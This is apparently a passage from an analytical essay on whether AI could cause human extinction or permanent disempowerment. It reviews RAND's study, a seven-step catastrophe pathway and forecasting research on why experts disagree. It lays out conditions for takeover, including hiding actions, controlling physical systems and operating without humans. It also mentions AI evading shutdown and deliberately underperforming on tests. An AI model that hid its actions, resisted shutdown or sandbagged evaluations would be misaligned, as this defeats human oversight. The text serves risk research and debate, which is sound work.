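Vermeer explains how hard it would be to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people alive, an attacker would have to kill all but one in every two million.

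The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and could keep going without human support. Vermeer considers this very hard but says it is "not absurd" to think that AI could do it. The team had found two threats that might be enough to cause extinction.

If we assume the AI has the goal, the other three requirements are the familiar problems of starting with few resources. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, according to the study, AI could cause great devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. An AI with a few rented servers would first have to get both.

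The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one death for every 7,800 people in the country. The group argues that once an AI controlled humanity, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked.

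This is a fair criticism of using RAND's result to argue that an AI could not defeat humanity. But the Dutch surrendered to a large German army that had already invaded, and the Allies freed them five years later. The example shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but it doesn't show that one can start with very few resources or keep control permanently.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki published in October 2026, covers more kinds of defeat. It separates extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live on in comfort but could never regain influence over their future. For a sudden catastrophe, it sets out a typical pathway:

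1. AI starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. Civilization suffers a catastrophe.
6. People cannot preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. The loss becomes permanent.

The Sienickis insist that each step needs its own argument. For example, evidence that AI could break into a power company's computers supports the first step and perhaps the second, but it does little to show whether engineers could restore the power. People might instead be disempowered by handing over one decision after another until they have no realistic way to take them back.

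The Sienickis' main concept, the gap between AI systems' capabilities and people's capacity to control them, would be hard to measure because, as they acknowledge, neither has an agreed scale. Their method is most useful for finding which step an argument has skipped. Many arguments based on an AI's brilliance go straight from the first step to the last.

### What a human search can rule out

The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that nothing would limit a superintelligence to the three fields RAND's team examined in its study. The group says the team was in effect trying to predict the choices of something far cleverer than itself. A commenter replies that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the group should have begun by naming a method the team had missed.

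How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely the searchers were to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI with few resources has some workable route to victory. If human analysts would find such a route only 20% of the time, their failure lowers the chance that one exists to about 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a way to win exists. If searchers would find it 90% of the time when it exists, their failure to find it lowers that chance to about 9%. Nobody knows whether 90% is close to the right figure for a search on behalf of a superintelligence. Chess players gave too little weight to what they had not yet seen when they assumed that no computer could beat a master who had an extra rook in a slow game.

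Nielsen discusses a similar problem with "ice-nine", a fictional form of ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. Some people argue that ice-nine must be impossible because otherwise water molecules would already have formed it by chance. Nielsen replies that the fact that this hasn't happened makes an accident unlikely, but is very little evidence about whether someone could design it. Similarly, no human group has conquered the world from a few computers, which shows that doing so is hard for humans.

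Nielsen suggests splitting the question in two: whether a cheap and simple way to destroy humanity exists, and whether a superintelligence could discover it. This avoids assuming that the AI can do anything it likes. His intuition is that the answer to both is yes, but he admits that neither is obvious.

Limits that apply to every method are more reassuring than a list of methods that failed. Nielsen notes that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics and probably could not solve certain mathematical problems quickly. Vermeer's condition is more useful. To cause extinction, an AI must be able to keep operating without human support, and this applies to every route to extinction, including those his team never considered. It does not apply to every kind of defeat, since an AI could conquer people and keep them working.

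Opponents might also be able to limit what a superintelligence could achieve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could neutralize a country's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines or building a perfect missile defense. It reports that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Because this forecast is about particular technologies, it is easier to check than a claim that people would always find a countermeasure.

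### Why the two sides do not converge

If the evidence were clear, well-informed people who studied it together should come to agree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

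The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. From start to end, the median forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the skeptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried experts. Six worried experts lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk, much as Nielsen's paradox about successful warnings would suggest. So some of the small change had nothing to do with the skeptics' arguments.

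The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute it mainly to disagreements about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They do not say how much each disagreement contributes, but the answers to other questions give some idea.

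| Outcome | Worried experts | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction or another very bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| The same, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The very bad outcomes include the death of half of humanity and a large fall in well-being, and people misusing AI could cause them too. The worried experts' forecast for 2100 is 600 times the skeptics' for extinction alone, but less than five times theirs when the question also covers these outcomes. This suggests that the difficulty of killing everyone matters a lot to the skeptics. But the gap between the forecasts grows from 12 to 27 percentage points, so that difficulty cannot fully explain the disagreement.

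Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The skeptics therefore largely accepted that AI would become very capable, but doubted that this would soon give it power.

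The study's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, also leaves out defeat by an AI that permanently rules a large and prosperous population. A skeptic who thought such a defeat likely could still have given a very low forecast.

Participants also looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried experts would become less worried if it did not. But participants expected that learning the outcome would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

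METR's report on early 2026 came part of the way towards that finding when it judged small rogue deployments plausible.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger group, guests on Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to 2026, without asking them to take part. They used language models to extract the guests' reasoning and compared optimists with pessimists about existential risk. In pairs that disagreed, about 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and only 11% values.

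One of their examples compares the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could make one AI's failure recoverable. These disagreements concern premise (4) and the balance of power, and people can gather evidence on both.

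Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the models that sorted their arguments may have misclassified some of them. But the result agrees with Rosenberg and colleagues' finding that moral conflict is not the main problem. Koçak and colleagues think research can narrow disagreements about causes, and that new evidence can lead to updated forecasts. The forecasters' experience suggests this will be slow. Each group said it would learn a great deal if people who already shared its views changed their minds, and the skeptics gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps.

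### Who has to prove what

Neither side should win by default because the other cannot prove its case, though people often argue as if one does. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, shows why with an example. Suppose one side of a die has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. If someone asks how confident to be that a star will come up, one sixth is reasonable, because only one side is known to have a star. If someone asks whether a star could come up, four sixths is reasonable, because up to four sides might have one.

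A defender who describes a possible pathway has shown that an AI could win, and a critic who finds an obstacle has ruled out only that pathway. Neither has shown how confident anyone should be that the AI would win.

Someone who defends the claim without saying how the AI would win still needs evidence that it would be stronger in this kind of contest, would be trying to win and would not start from a position too weak for it to win. They should also say what resources the AI starts with and what counts as defeat. To answer Barnett and colleagues, they should make at least one prediction about weaker systems that could turn out to be wrong.

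A critic can reject a pathway without explaining how humanity would win. But to conclude that the AI would lose, the critic has to identify an obstacle that other pathways share, such as the need for chips or the presence of equally capable rivals, and explain why the AI could not get around it.

Some observations should move both sides:

| What people could test | Should move critics | Should move defenders |
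|---|---|---|
| Rogue copies of an AI | They survive a determined effort to shut them down | Searchers keep finding them quickly, even as models improve |
| Realistic exercises with unequal resources | AI often wins from a very weak start | AI wins only when the sides start nearly equal |
| Engineering new devices | Complex designs work with very few experiments | Better models still need many experiments |
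| Defense with AI tools | The tools fail or side with the attacker | Defenders stay loyal and keep up with the strongest attackers |

An AI that expected to gain from looking weak might deliberately do badly in such tests. A defender of the claim can reasonably raise this possibility, but using it to explain away every failure makes the claim unfalsifiable again. Testers can reduce the problem by rewarding success, looking for signs of deliberate failure and running the same exercise with many different models. Both sides should also say before the test which results would change their minds, and by how much.
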